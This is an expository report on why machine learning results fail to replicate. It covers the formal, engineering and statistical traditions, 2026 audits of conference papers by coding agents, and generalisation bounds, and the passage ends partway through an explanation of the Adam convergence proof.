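# Why machine learning research produces non-replicable results: the formal, engineering and statistical traditions

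## Three traditions in machine learning and two meanings of "replicate"

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs find patterns in data and use them to make predictions, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research papers in the field report experiments in which researchers run a proposed method on some data and compare its score with those of earlier methods. Other researchers have often repeated such experiments and failed to get the reported results. One explanation is that machine learning grew out of mathematics, engineering and statistics, which have different standards for a good result, so a paper can meet one standard without anyone checking it against the others.

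In an invented example, a paper presents a new way of training programs to name the object in a photograph. On a public collection of photographs, a program trained the new way gets 79.4 per cent right and one trained the usual way gets 78.2 per cent, so the paper reports a gain of 1.2 points. Some months later, another group writes its own version of the method, tries it on the same photographs and finds no gain.

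The program in such a paper is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function built in layers, with many adjustable numbers called weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how researchers set these weights. Training starts with some initial weights and examples with known answers, such as a picture of a dog labelled "dog". A learning algorithm measures how far the network's answers are from the labels on average, then changes the weights in small steps to reduce this error. A network can do well on its training examples by fitting chance patterns in them, so the researchers score the trained network on a held-out test set, which they use neither for training nor for choosing settings.

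The statistician Leo Breiman used such a split in the 1970s while consulting for the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine without having a chemist study its mass spectrum, a chart of the fragments into which the molecule breaks. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls randomly dividing 30,000 known compounds into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. His program, a tree of yes-or-no questions, reached 95 per cent accuracy both on compounds with chlorine and on those without.

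The public collection of photographs in the invented case is a benchmark, a fixed dataset or task with a scoring rule that lets different groups compare their methods. The usual way of training is the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat. Both methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that the researchers choose before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and the number of examples processed before each step. Searching for good values is called hyperparameter tuning. If one method is tuned more than the other, it has an advantage unrelated to the idea behind it.

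Chance also affects results. The initial weights are usually random numbers, and a single number, the random seed, fixes them along with the other random choices in a run. Small differences in the initial weights can grow into significantly different behaviour later, a sensitivity that Stein and Raidl count among the basic properties of neural network training. Running the same method with another seed will probably change the score a little. If a paper reports a gain of 1.2 points, it matters a good deal whether that change is a tenth of a point or more than a whole point.

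The authors may have tuned their own method for weeks and left the baseline on its default settings, or they may have had a lucky seed. The second group may have made a mistake. The two scores in the paper are consistent with any of these explanations.

### Rerunning a study and repeating it

Suppose the second group had first downloaded and run the original code and data, and had got 79.4 and 78.2 again. The result would then be reproducible, meaning that the same code and data give the same numbers. Replicability is a stronger standard, met when a new study, with its own code, data or design, reaches the same scientific conclusion. The result fails this standard because the second group's own version shows no gain. External validity is how widely a finding applies, for example whether the new training method also helps with hospital X-rays or with a network a hundred times the size.

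*Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) uses the first two words in this way, following a 2019 report of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It takes the term external validity from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1957 distinguished it from internal validity, which is whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment. In practice the terms overlap. A group that repeats a study on new data tests both whether the original conclusion was right and how widely it applies. If the effect disappears, the group may not know whether the conclusion was wrong or just doesn't extend to the new data.

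Breiman's consulting work shows how much the choice of test data matters. For the chlorine problem, he drew the test compounds at random from the same database as the training compounds, so the 95 per cent is an estimate for other compounds like those in the database. In another project, he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles a day ahead, training on five years of weather and pollution records and testing on the next two. This test was closer to what a forecaster faces, and the project failed because the final predictor raised too many false alarms.

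Definitions of "replicable" still differ in some details. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computer scientists, calls a computational result replicable when an independent group obtains it using code and other materials that the group developed entirely by itself. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) adopts this wording. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can check social science papers, instead defines replicability as applying the same methods to new data. The second group in the invented case wrote new code but kept the old photographs, so its work is a replication attempt under the ACM's definition but not under *REPRO-Bench*'s.

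Some current research fits neither term well. A study that sends questions to a company's language model depends on a system the company can change at any time. Someone who repeats the study a year later with the original scripts has the same code but perhaps a different model. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* places such attempts in a gap between the ACM's two definitions.

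Older papers can mislead readers more, because some use "replicability" and "reproducibility" in opposite senses. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, uses "replicability" for the exact rerunning of an experiment, which he values little. He values "reproducibility", which requires changing the experiment. He illustrates this with the speed of light. In the seventeenth century the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and inferred that light takes time to travel. Many of his contemporaries preferred explanations based on the motions of Jupiter and its moons. More than fifty years later, James Bradley's work on small shifts in the apparent positions of stars persuaded most of them, though it shared almost nothing with Rømer's observations except the conclusion. Drummond infers that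 the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more it can prove. He considers exact repetition weak evidence, useful at best for catching fraud.

The vocabulary has not settled since. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and sorted them under eight concerns, from whether the original authors can get the same numbers twice to whether software keeps running as people, code and data change. The largest group, about a fifth of the papers, dealt with how to decide which of several models is best. Only 15.8 per cent dealt mainly with replicability in the sense used here, where a different team works with different code or data.

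Code that reruns perfectly can support a false conclusion. Suppose the paper's 1.2-point gain came from trying fifty settings for the new method and one for the baseline, and the published code has the winning settings and the seed written in. Anyone who runs it will see the gain, because they are rerunning the same unfair comparison. Herrmann and colleagues make the same point when they define computational reproducibility as getting the same result from the code on the data provided, whether or not the code, the design or the analysis contains errors.

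Raff and colleagues cite a real case from metric learning, a technique that trains networks to place similar items close together. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found in 2020 that papers comparing new methods with old ones in this area had also introduced new kinds of network layer and different training algorithms. The whole improvement appeared to come from the proposed idea, so however well the code ran, the reported effects were misleadingly large.

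Rerunning code is still worthwhile, although Drummond comes close to calling it pointless. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) goes to the other extreme and calls reproducibility a necessary precursor to replicability. Logically, that seems too strong, since Bradley confirmed Rømer's conclusion without repeating any of his observations. But working code is very useful when a replication fails, because the failure alone shows only that two papers disagree. With the original scripts, the second group could swap in its own settings one at a time until the 1.2 points vanished, and would then know where they came from.

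### The diagnosis of Herrmann and colleagues

The best-known attempt to explain these failures by the field's ancestry is a position paper, a format for arguments about how a field should work. Herrmann and nine colleagues published it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. They think researchers can follow all the outward forms of an experiment and be generally unaware that something essential is missing. They believe one of the main reasons is that machine learning sits between the formal sciences and real-world applications, and they don't blame fraud or individual carelessness.

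They distinguish three perspectives, which correspond to the traditions in this report. Researchers in the formal-science tradition define abstract objects and prove statements about them, as mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists do. This work offers certainty and deep insight, but its proofs very often rest on strongly simplifying assumptions, which make them a poor guide to complicated phenomena in the world. For example, an implementation running on a real machine is usually more complex than the algorithm in the theorem.

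The engineering tradition builds working systems and judges a method by whether it improves performance on a task. Herrmann and colleagues credit it with "incredible application improvements" but think it lacks attention to scope. Engineers do not always design their experiments so that the results carry over to other applications, and they often don't say which application they have in mind. In the invented case, the researchers wrote that their method "beats the baseline" but never said for which pictures, networks or computing budgets they expected this to hold.

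The applied-statistics tradition designs experiments and uses samples to draw uncertain conclusions about a wider population. Herrmann and colleagues say they adopt this perspective, and they call it "particularly suited" to explaining why research fails to replicate. Seven of the ten worked in departments of statistics or medical biometry. When they set out the three perspectives, they say that all have blind spots but describe only those of the other two.

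That asymmetry calls for some caution, though the paper also criticizes how statistics is used. A later part warns at length against the routine use of significance tests, which indicate whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Such tests add little to a badly designed comparison. The paper even attributes the replication crises in other empirical sciences largely to the ritual use of statistics. This is hard to reconcile with any simple version of its thesis, because psychologists learn far more about experimental design and statistical inference than most computer scientists do, and psychology still had a replication crisis.

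The paper cites many studies in which published findings failed to hold up, and these make a strong case that the problem exists, but the link to the three traditions is an interpretation. The paper does not, for example, compare the replication rate of researchers who trained as statisticians with that of researchers who trained as engineers. It also names other causes, such as pressure to publish and the preference of journals and conferences for positive results, which would affect a field whatever its origins. Much of its argument depends on a further distinction between exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, and confirmatory research, which tests them.

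### Where the division comes from

The three-part scheme is much older than the worry about replication, and began as a quarrel over what kind of subject computing is. In 1976 the computer scientist Peter Wegner described three research paradigms, mathematical, engineering and empirical. He thought the empirical paradigm had dominated the 1950s, the mathematical one the 1960s and the engineering one the 1970s. In 1989 an ACM task force took up the division to redesign the teaching of the subject. In *Computing as a Discipline*, Denning, Comer and colleagues (1989) described three "cultural styles" and listed the steps of each. Theory involves defining objects, stating a theorem, proving it and interpreting the result. Abstraction, their word for modelling and experiment, involves forming a hypothesis, making a prediction, and collecting and analysing data. Design involves stating requirements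 and specifications, building the system and testing it.

Eden (2007), in *Three Paradigms of Computer Science*, recast the styles as rival philosophies. His rationalists treat programs as mathematical objects and seek certain knowledge of them through deduction. His technocrats, mostly software engineers, accept probable knowledge of a program's reliability from tests. His scientists combine deduction with experiment. Eden regarded these positions as mutually exclusive and argued for the scientific one.

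| | Mathematics | Engineering | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denning and colleagues | theory | design | abstraction (modelling and experiment) |
| Eden | rationalist | technocratic | scientific |
| Tedre and Sutinen | mathematical | engineering | scientific |
| Herrmann and colleagues | formal science | engineering | applied statistics |

The schemes differ in the last column, where the older authors had in mind natural science, with its hypotheses about how things work, while Herrmann and colleagues put statistics, with its samples and populations. Eden even listed machine learning among the branches of computing that already followed the methods of natural science. Seventeen years later, Herrmann and colleagues describe a field that is driven largely by proofs and improved applications and is not yet a full empirical science.

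The version that computing teachers know best comes from Matti Tedre and Erkki Sutinen's 2008 paper *Three Traditions of Computing*. *Four Traditions Revisited* (2026), a short essay on software development, reproduces their table of strengths and weaknesses. Two of the weaknesses anticipate the 2024 diagnosis: the mathematical tradition is limited to axiomatic systems, and the engineering tradition generalises poorly. Unlike Herrmann and colleagues, Tedre and Sutinen also list weaknesses of the scientific tradition, namely results that researchers cannot compare and doubt about what counts as proper science. The 2026 essay is sceptical of the scheme. It treats the engineering and scientific traditions as nearly identical in practice, and holds that most working programmers belong to neither because they learned a craft from examples and mentors.

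Tedre later defended the engineers in *Computing as Engineering* (2009), arguing that critics usually judge engineering by the criteria of science or mathematics, which are largely incommensurable with its own. An engineer has to deliver something that works, on time and within budget. This is a fair reply to anyone who faults a factory's image classifier because it would fail in a hospital. It is a weaker defence of a research paper's claim that one method is better than another, because readers will assume the claim holds beyond the benchmark.

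Statistics had its own dispute, famously described in Breiman's 2001 essay, subtitled "The Two Cultures". In the data-modelling culture, to which he assigned 98 per cent of statisticians, analysts assume that a random process of known form generated the data, estimate its parameters and check the fit with yes-or-no tests. Members of the algorithmic culture, the other 2 per cent and many people outside statistics, treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) retrospectively describes the split as one between statisticians and computer scientists.

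Breiman sided with the minority, and his complaints cover much of what the 2024 account leaves out. He wrote that when analysts fit a model to data, their conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. He described a university study of sex discrimination in salaries that fitted a linear formula with 25 other variables and found the coefficient for gender significant at the 5 per cent level. People accepted this as strong evidence, although the "sample" was the entire faculty and it was unclear whether the data could answer the question. In a simulation with seven variables, he found that the standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. Breiman was criticising a habit of modelling, which is a different part of statistics from the careful experimental design that Herrmann and colleagues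 recommend. But the statistical tradition can also produce confident results that rest on an unchecked assumption.

The same researcher may work in all three traditions, proving that a training method converges, getting it to run fast enough to beat the baseline, and then reporting averages and significance tests in a table. Denning and colleagues found theory, modelling and design so intertwined in computing that they thought it irrational to call any one of them fundamental. They added that each requires separate skills, and that people who have one set generally lack the others. Herrmann and colleagues see the same difficulty in how universities train researchers. The standard curriculum recommendations for computer science made statistics a core topic only in 2023, and almost no degree programme in the area includes a course devoted to designing and analysing experiments.

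## How many published results hold up when checked

For a long time, the main evidence on this question came from one researcher, Edward Raff. For his 2019 paper, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, he tried to program the methods of 255 papers by hand from their text, without looking at the authors' code. He counted an attempt as a success if his program confirmed at least three-quarters of a paper's claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 per cent. Although the title uses the word "reproducible", Raff was testing replicability, because he wrote new code for every paper.

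The other 93 papers are not necessarily wrong. A reimplementation can fail because the method never worked, because the paper leaves out a step, or because the person writing the new code makes a mistake. A successful reimplementation doesn't show that the original comparison was fair, since someone who rebuilds a method and its baseline exactly as the paper describes them will also reproduce any unfairness between them.

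Few people followed Raff's example of replicating papers with new code. In a later survey, he and his colleagues call this kind of replication "highly understudied" and point to the labour involved. In medicine or the social sciences, a new study is often the easiest way to check an old one. Machine learning researchers share so much code that they can usually do something easier, such as rerun the original code.

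Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and fix programs with little supervision, have since made checking much cheaper. In 2025 they were still poor at it. *PaperBench* tested whether they could replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from scratch, using marking schemes that the papers' authors had helped to write. The best agent earned an average of 21.0 per cent of the marks. By the summer of 2026, people were running newer agents on thousands of papers. By comparison, *MLRC 2026* (2026), the page of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an older annual event for such studies, lists 16 accepted papers for this year.

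### Three checks with coding agents

The largest check was an open competition run from 15 July to 2 August 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Participants picked a paper from ICML 2026, had an AI agent try to reproduce its main claims, and published a logbook of the commands, results and failures. An automated judge then assessed the logbook. The organisers encouraged several teams to try the same paper (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026).

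The agents followed Hugging Face's guide *Reproducing ICML 2026*, which required an attempt even when the authors had released no code or data. If the full experiment was not feasible, an agent could run a toy version but had to label it as one. An agent could also replace a company's closed model with a similar open one, which did not count as a toy version unless the closed model was the paper's own contribution.

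In 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 ICML papers. That is about 35 per cent of the 6,352 papers accepted, a total taken from a Chinese news report, *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026). *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a post by Abid, gives the organisers' results. The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51 per cent of the papers and rated 266 papers, or 12 per cent, as fully reproduced. At least one claim came out as false or contested in 23 per cent. Many other attempts were inconclusive.

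In July 2026 SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit of a more select group: all 168 papers that ICML chose for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. SAI's agents downloaded the code, models and data, set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper claim by claim. They confirmed more than 40 per cent of a paper's claims in 34 cases, and more than 80 per cent in only eight.

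Press accounts divide these numbers by different totals. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the technology site 机器之心, divides them by the 105 reruns that SAI completed. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) divides them by the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Both totals appear to be real subsets of the audit, but it is unclear which of them the 34 and the eight belong to. The choice makes little difference. The share of papers above the 40 per cent mark is 32 per cent with the first total and 37 per cent with the second, and the share above 80 per cent is eight or nine per cent.

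More seriously, 程 describes 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, but these are just the papers left after subtracting the 34. They would include a paper with a third of its claims confirmed and one whose experiments were too expensive to run.

The third check examined code without trying to repeat whole experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 experimental papers from the main track of NeurIPS, another of the field's leading conferences. They built a program called AuditOwl, in which one agent compares a paper's claims with its code and a second pass tries to refute whatever the agent reports. Among the 87 papers with code, 609 discrepancies survived this second pass, with a median of seven per paper. AuditOwl rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. The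 study set no threshold for failing a paper, so it gives no failure rate.

### Why attempts failed

A claim can fail a check for reasons unrelated to its truth, most simply because there is no code to run. Only 104 of the 168 ICML orals had public code, and AuditOwl could not retrieve code for 13 of the 100 NeurIPS papers. 机器之心 remarks that a paper without code becomes impossible to challenge. Ranking papers by the number of errors found would therefore penalise the researchers who had been most open.

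Much of the code that authors do publish is incomplete. For only eight of the 100 papers, AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced, and missing code was one of the two main kinds of discrepancy. SAI's agents ran into missing files, unfinished instructions and broken dependencies, which are external software packages that no longer work with the authors' code. Researchers who try to reuse such code often post complaints on GitHub, the site that hosts most of it. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses these complaints as a record of what blocks reproduction.

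Authors can often repair this kind of failure if someone asks them. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit, run by the conference's organisers, in which agents reported problems and the authors could respond. The first round covered 74 figures and 59 tables. Human reviewers compared the regenerated plots with the published ones and judged the match to be good wherever the code ran within the budget. Ten papers with open problems went through a second round, after which the authors resolved the remaining concerns by explaining or revising their work. Because the reviewers' judgement excludes code that did not run, it can't be compared with SAI's figures. Still, the audit suggests that an outsider's failed first attempt is a poor guide to whether the authors' results exist.

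Four of the ICML orals depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can rerun those experiments. A new study could still test the broader conclusion with another model, but a conflicting result could reflect a difference between the models.

Computing power is a more common limit. SAI estimated that a complete rerun of an ICML oral would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. For 17 of the 105 papers the estimate exceeded $100,000, and for the most expensive it was close to $2.2 million. In the open competition, Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied. The total, $15,000, would have paid for fewer than two reruns at the median cost. Participants could spend their own money, and many ICML papers are no doubt cheaper to rerun than the orals, but most teams had to scale down some part of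 the experiments.

In one entry, a team on Hugging Face tested a method for matching photographs taken from different viewpoints and concluded that the paper's claimed 18 per cent gain "does not reproduce at reduced scale". This leaves open whether the gain appears at full scale. Ighomena (2026), in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a paper about whether reasoning models know when to stop thinking, using a different model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

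A further entry, also titled *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, substituted a different measurement, which was whether a model solved more problems when given several attempts at each. It did so on the grounds that most of the conference's language-model papers claim better accuracy, reasoning or efficiency. The result describes the model the team sampled and has almost no bearing on any particular paper's method.

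SAI's scores give a rough idea of how much such limits matter. Its agents confirmed 28 to 30 per cent of the claims in the median paper. When SAI excluded experiments that its agents had not run, had stopped early or had lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42 and 50 per cent, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be included. Unfinished runs therefore explain a good part of the shortfall, but half or more of the remaining claims in a typical paper still went unconfirmed, even though the conference had chosen these papers as its best.

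The other main group of AuditOwl's findings was cases where the code runs but does something other than what the paper describes. The reported score may be genuine, but it belongs to a different method, so a reader who builds the described method may not get it. One ICML oral presented a table of reliability scores from a judge model, which grades the output of other models. In the published code, SAI found neither the judge model nor any script that could produce the table, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the table is accurate.

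A mismatch can also contradict the claim directly. Another oral advertised a method that trains only 0.77 per cent of a model's weights. In the version the authors released, the figure was 6.31 per cent, about eight times as much. Since the small number was a main selling point, this discrepancy counts against the paper even if every accuracy score in it is correct. (The authors may have released the wrong file, which would make it an error of publication.)

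Otherwise, the only direct evidence against a finding is a fair test that gives a different result, and the competition produced some. The confirmed problems Abid lists include a flawed theorem about robustness, scores distorted by padding tokens (filler symbols that make texts equally long), and experiments too short to reach the point where the claim broke down. Several authors agreed with the findings and began to correct their papers. These cases are much better evidence than the figure of 23 per cent of papers with a false or contested claim, because that figure comes from the automated judge.

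### How far to trust the automated checkers

The AuditOwl study includes the most useful test of such judgements. Eleven machine learning researchers examined 120 of the program's findings, drawn from 30 papers. They considered two of the findings (1.7 per cent) incorrect, and 10 per cent either incorrect or trivial. Allowing for chance in a sample of this size, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, which would still be low. The discrepancies AuditOwl reports are therefore nearly always real, but the researchers' verdicts do not show whether they undermine the papers' conclusions.

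Their check also didn't measure how many errors AuditOwl missed. Measuring that requires papers whose errors are already known. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested checkers this way on studies of public policy. About eighteen months earlier, the best models had found around 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026 they found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent in papers with a single error each. A checker built on the older GPT-5 found about six in ten, according to 程. But the 99 per cent applies to types of error that the researchers had catalogued beforehand, and a machine learning project with thousands of lines of code may contain others.

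Judging a new experiment is harder than finding a mistake in an existing text or program, because the agent must first carry out the experiment properly. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 social science papers whose results were already known to reproduce, giving agents the data and a description of the methods but not the analysis code. Some attempts failed, partly because of the agents' own errors. In an ordinary audit, where nobody knows the right answer in advance, such failures would count against the papers.

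The ICML competition gives similar reason for caution, because independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11 per cent of those examined. The rate must be higher among papers that more than one team attempted, since a conflict requires at least two attempts. If all 242 are among the 23 per cent with a false or contested claim, as the word "contested" suggests, they make up almost half of that group. Some conflicts may be informative, for example when a method works on one model but not on another. But reviewers also overturned some of the claimed falsifications.

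The competition's rules may also have influenced the results. A verified claim earned two points and a toy-scale result one, which favoured claims that were quick to confirm. There was also a special prize for the best falsification. The organisers read the winning logbooks but could hardly have read all 6,816. The automated judge had to rely on what the agents had recorded.

This dependence matters because agents seem to check results best when they run the code themselves. In a twelve-week project, 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) calls them reliable checkers "when they run the code". AuditOwl partly meets this condition, since about half of its findings come with a small program that a human can run to confirm the problem.

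Another weakness of scores like SAI's is that they depend on what counts as one claim. Suppose a paper's main table compares a new method with a baseline on ten datasets. An agent could treat the table as a single claim that the new method is better, or as ten claims, one for each number. If nine of the numbers match, the paper scores 90 per cent when they are counted separately and perhaps zero when the table is a single claim. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, tried to make agents more dependable by having them list a paper's claims as targets and attach evidence to each. Repeated runs on the same paper still produced different targets and differed in how closely they matched its numbers. A paper near the 40 per cent line in SAI's audit might have crossed it if its claims had been divided differently.

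### What the numbers leave open

Raff's 63.5 per cent, the ICML competition's 12 and SAI's eight or nine measure different things, so the lower figures do not show that research has become less reliable. Raff wrote his own code and counted a paper as reproduced once he had confirmed three-quarters of its claims. The competition counted only papers that teams reproduced in full within 19 days, often with very little computing power. SAI's agents ran the authors' own code, and any experiment they could not finish lowered the score.

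The studies also sampled papers differently. Participants in the competition chose their own papers, and probably avoided many that looked obscure or expensive to reproduce. The ICML orals are a small, highly selected group of papers that may need more computing power than average. Only Iversen and colleagues drew a random sample, and they counted discrepancies between papers and code, not false conclusions.

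The numbers also do not show that machine learning is worse than other fields. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran an automated check on the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five economics journals. The check flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78 per cent). Economists are trained in statistical inference, so the applied-statistics tradition evidently does not prevent mismatches between an article and its calculations. Many of the mismatches may be minor, and an automated flag does not refute a result in either field.

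SAI and AuditOwl mainly tested reproducibility, as did the competition wherever its teams used the authors' code. A paper can pass such a test and still be wrong, as the metric-learning papers were. Some of the 266 fully reproduced ICML papers may have the same flaw, which would not show up in a successful logbook. A paper whose code crashes on an outsider's machine may also describe a method that works well. The share of conclusions that would fail in a new study could therefore be higher or lower than any of these percentages.

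To estimate the share of published results that hold up, researchers would need to draw papers at random, write new code for them and test each conclusion on suitable new data, with enough computing power to work at the original scale. Even rerunning the existing code at that scale would cost more than $1.7 million for the 17 most expensive ICML orals alone, by SAI's estimates.

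## Proofs about idealised objects

Most of those checks dealt with experiments, but many machine learning papers also contain theorems, which readers can check without a new dataset. If the reasoning is sound, the conclusion always follows from the assumptions. Researchers in the formal-science tradition seek this certainty and use the guarantees they prove to design algorithms or justify existing ones.

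### From definition to guarantee

Statistical learning theory studies when success on training data carries over to new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate it with a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to predict from a mango's colour and softness whether it is good. (Herrmann here is Daniel Herrmann, not the lead author of the 2024 position paper.) The theory represents each mango as a pair of numbers with a label, "good" or "not good". A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible pair, and the model class H is the set of classifiers the learning algorithm can choose from. A classifier's training error is the share of mangoes in the shopper's sample that it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it will get a new mango wrong. The crucial assumption is that old and new mangoes are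 independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution.

Suppose the shopper considers only rules of the form "good if the colour is below a and the softness is below b", with 100 possible values for each cut-off. H then contains 10,000 rules. For a single rule fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the training error on n mangoes is likely to stray from the true error. The chance of a gap larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the 10,000 rules has such a gap is at most 10,000 times that. Setting this total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

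ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ),

where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H has a training error within ε of its true error.

With 1,000 mangoes and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.08. The shopper can therefore pick whichever rule fits the sample best and be 95 per cent confident that its true error is at most 8 percentage points higher than its training error. This justifies the simplest learning algorithm, which returns the classifier with the fewest training errors. Theorists derived another algorithm directly from such bounds. It arranges several model classes by size and picks the classifier with the smallest sum of training error and bound, so it chooses from a larger class only when the better fit outweighs the larger bound. Either algorithm can still return a poor classifier. If the best mangoes have a middling colour, every rule in the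 shopper's class may be poor, though the shopper will probably see this from the training error.

The same formula supports a practice on which almost every experiment in the field depends. When H contains a single network, fixed before anyone looks at the test data, 10,000 test photographs give an ε of 1.4 points. (The guarantee weakens once researchers reuse the test set to choose between methods.)

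### A bound of 15 on an error rate

The numbers are very different for neural networks. A network might have a million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, and be trained on 50,000 examples, the size of the training set in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. Each weight has at most 2^32 possible values, so H contains at most 2^32,000,000 networks, and ln|H| is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 2n, which is 100,000, gives 222, and the square root is about 15. The theorem therefore guarantees that the true error exceeds the training error by no more than 15, which is true of any network because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. Lowering it below 1 would take 11 million examples, and lowering it to five percentage points would take 4.4 billion.

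Counting every possible setting of the weights is a crude measure of how flexible a class of networks is, but a better measure would not solve the problem. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, and it got all the training photographs and 85.75 per cent of the test photographs right. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again with the same settings. The network still got every training label right, which it could only do by memorising them, but it scored 9.78 per cent on the test set, about the same as guessing.

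The gap between training and test error was 14 points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones, although the model class, the algorithm and the number of examples were the same. A bound on this gap that depends only on those three things must hold in both cases, so it cannot be much below 0.9. The usual methods for preventing overfitting didn't explain the difference either. With two of them in use, test accuracy on the true labels rose only to 89 per cent.

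Many theorists now suspect that, among the huge number of networks that fit the training data perfectly, training tends to find a simple one. Sterkenburg and colleagues are unconvinced. Older theorems link the simplicity of a whole model class to performance on new data. The newer accounts define simplicity as some property of an individual network, such as small weights, but no theorem links that property to good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues think that calling the property simplicity obscures the substantial assumption that it helps networks generalise.

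Other theorists have found non-vacuous bounds by replacing ln|H| with a term for the compressed size of the trained network. Few networks have short descriptions, so one that compresses well is unlikely to fit a large dataset by luck. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to a language model with four billion weights. They treated the original model as given and counted only the change that their training made to it. To keep that change small, they trained a "teacher" in the usual way, then trained a much more restricted "student" to imitate it and rounded each of the student's adjustable numbers to one of five levels.

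The accuracy they could guarantee on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries was 6 to 11 points below the student's training accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. In three of the four areas, which had roughly 450,000 examples each, the size of the change lowered the guarantee by 7 or 8 points. By their formula, this reduction corresponds to several thousand bits, compared with 32 million for the network above.

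The guarantee applies to the student, which kept only 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. For the usual kind of fine-tuning, the bound was still vacuous. Earlier bounds also applied to a substitute rather than the original network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a bound for Meta's Llama 2 held for a version with weights cut down to two bits, and not necessarily for the model that people use. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) prove a bound for a simple substitute and then measure how often the substitute and the real network disagree on fresh, unlabelled examples. The real network's error can't exceed the substitute's error plus the rate of disagreement. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

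An ordinary test set is still a simpler way to check a particular network, and it usually gives a tighter bound. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, this is because the term for compressed size disappears when the bound is calculated on labelled examples not used in training. The newer bounds are more interesting as partial explanations of why large networks generalise at all.

None of them removes the assumption about where the data come from. Zhu and colleagues state that their guarantee fails if the questions in use differ from those in training, unless labelled examples of the new kind are available. The guarantee also requires that the original model not depend on the training questions, which would be false if the model had already been trained on some of these public questions. Likewise, an image classifier with a tight bound for one hospital's X-rays has no guarantee for another hospital's.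 Many failures of external validity are of this kind, and a tighter bound would not have prevented them.

### Proofs and explanations that turned out to be wrong

A proof can also contain a mistake that readers overlook for years. The best-known example is the proof that Adam, the most popular algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, converges. Kingma and Ba published it in 2015, when they introduced the algorithm. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that Kingma and Ba's paper has nearly 250,000 citations.

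The proof is about an idealised game. In each round, the algorithm chooses a number x between −1 and 1, then is shown a loss function and incurs the loss at x. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed x, chosen with hindsight. An algorithm converges in this sense if its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Ordinary gradient descent moves x downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. Adam also divides this amount by √v, where v is a running average of recent squared slopes, so that its steps have a similar size whether the slopes are steep or shallow. (It averages the slopes themselves too, but the example below switches that off.)

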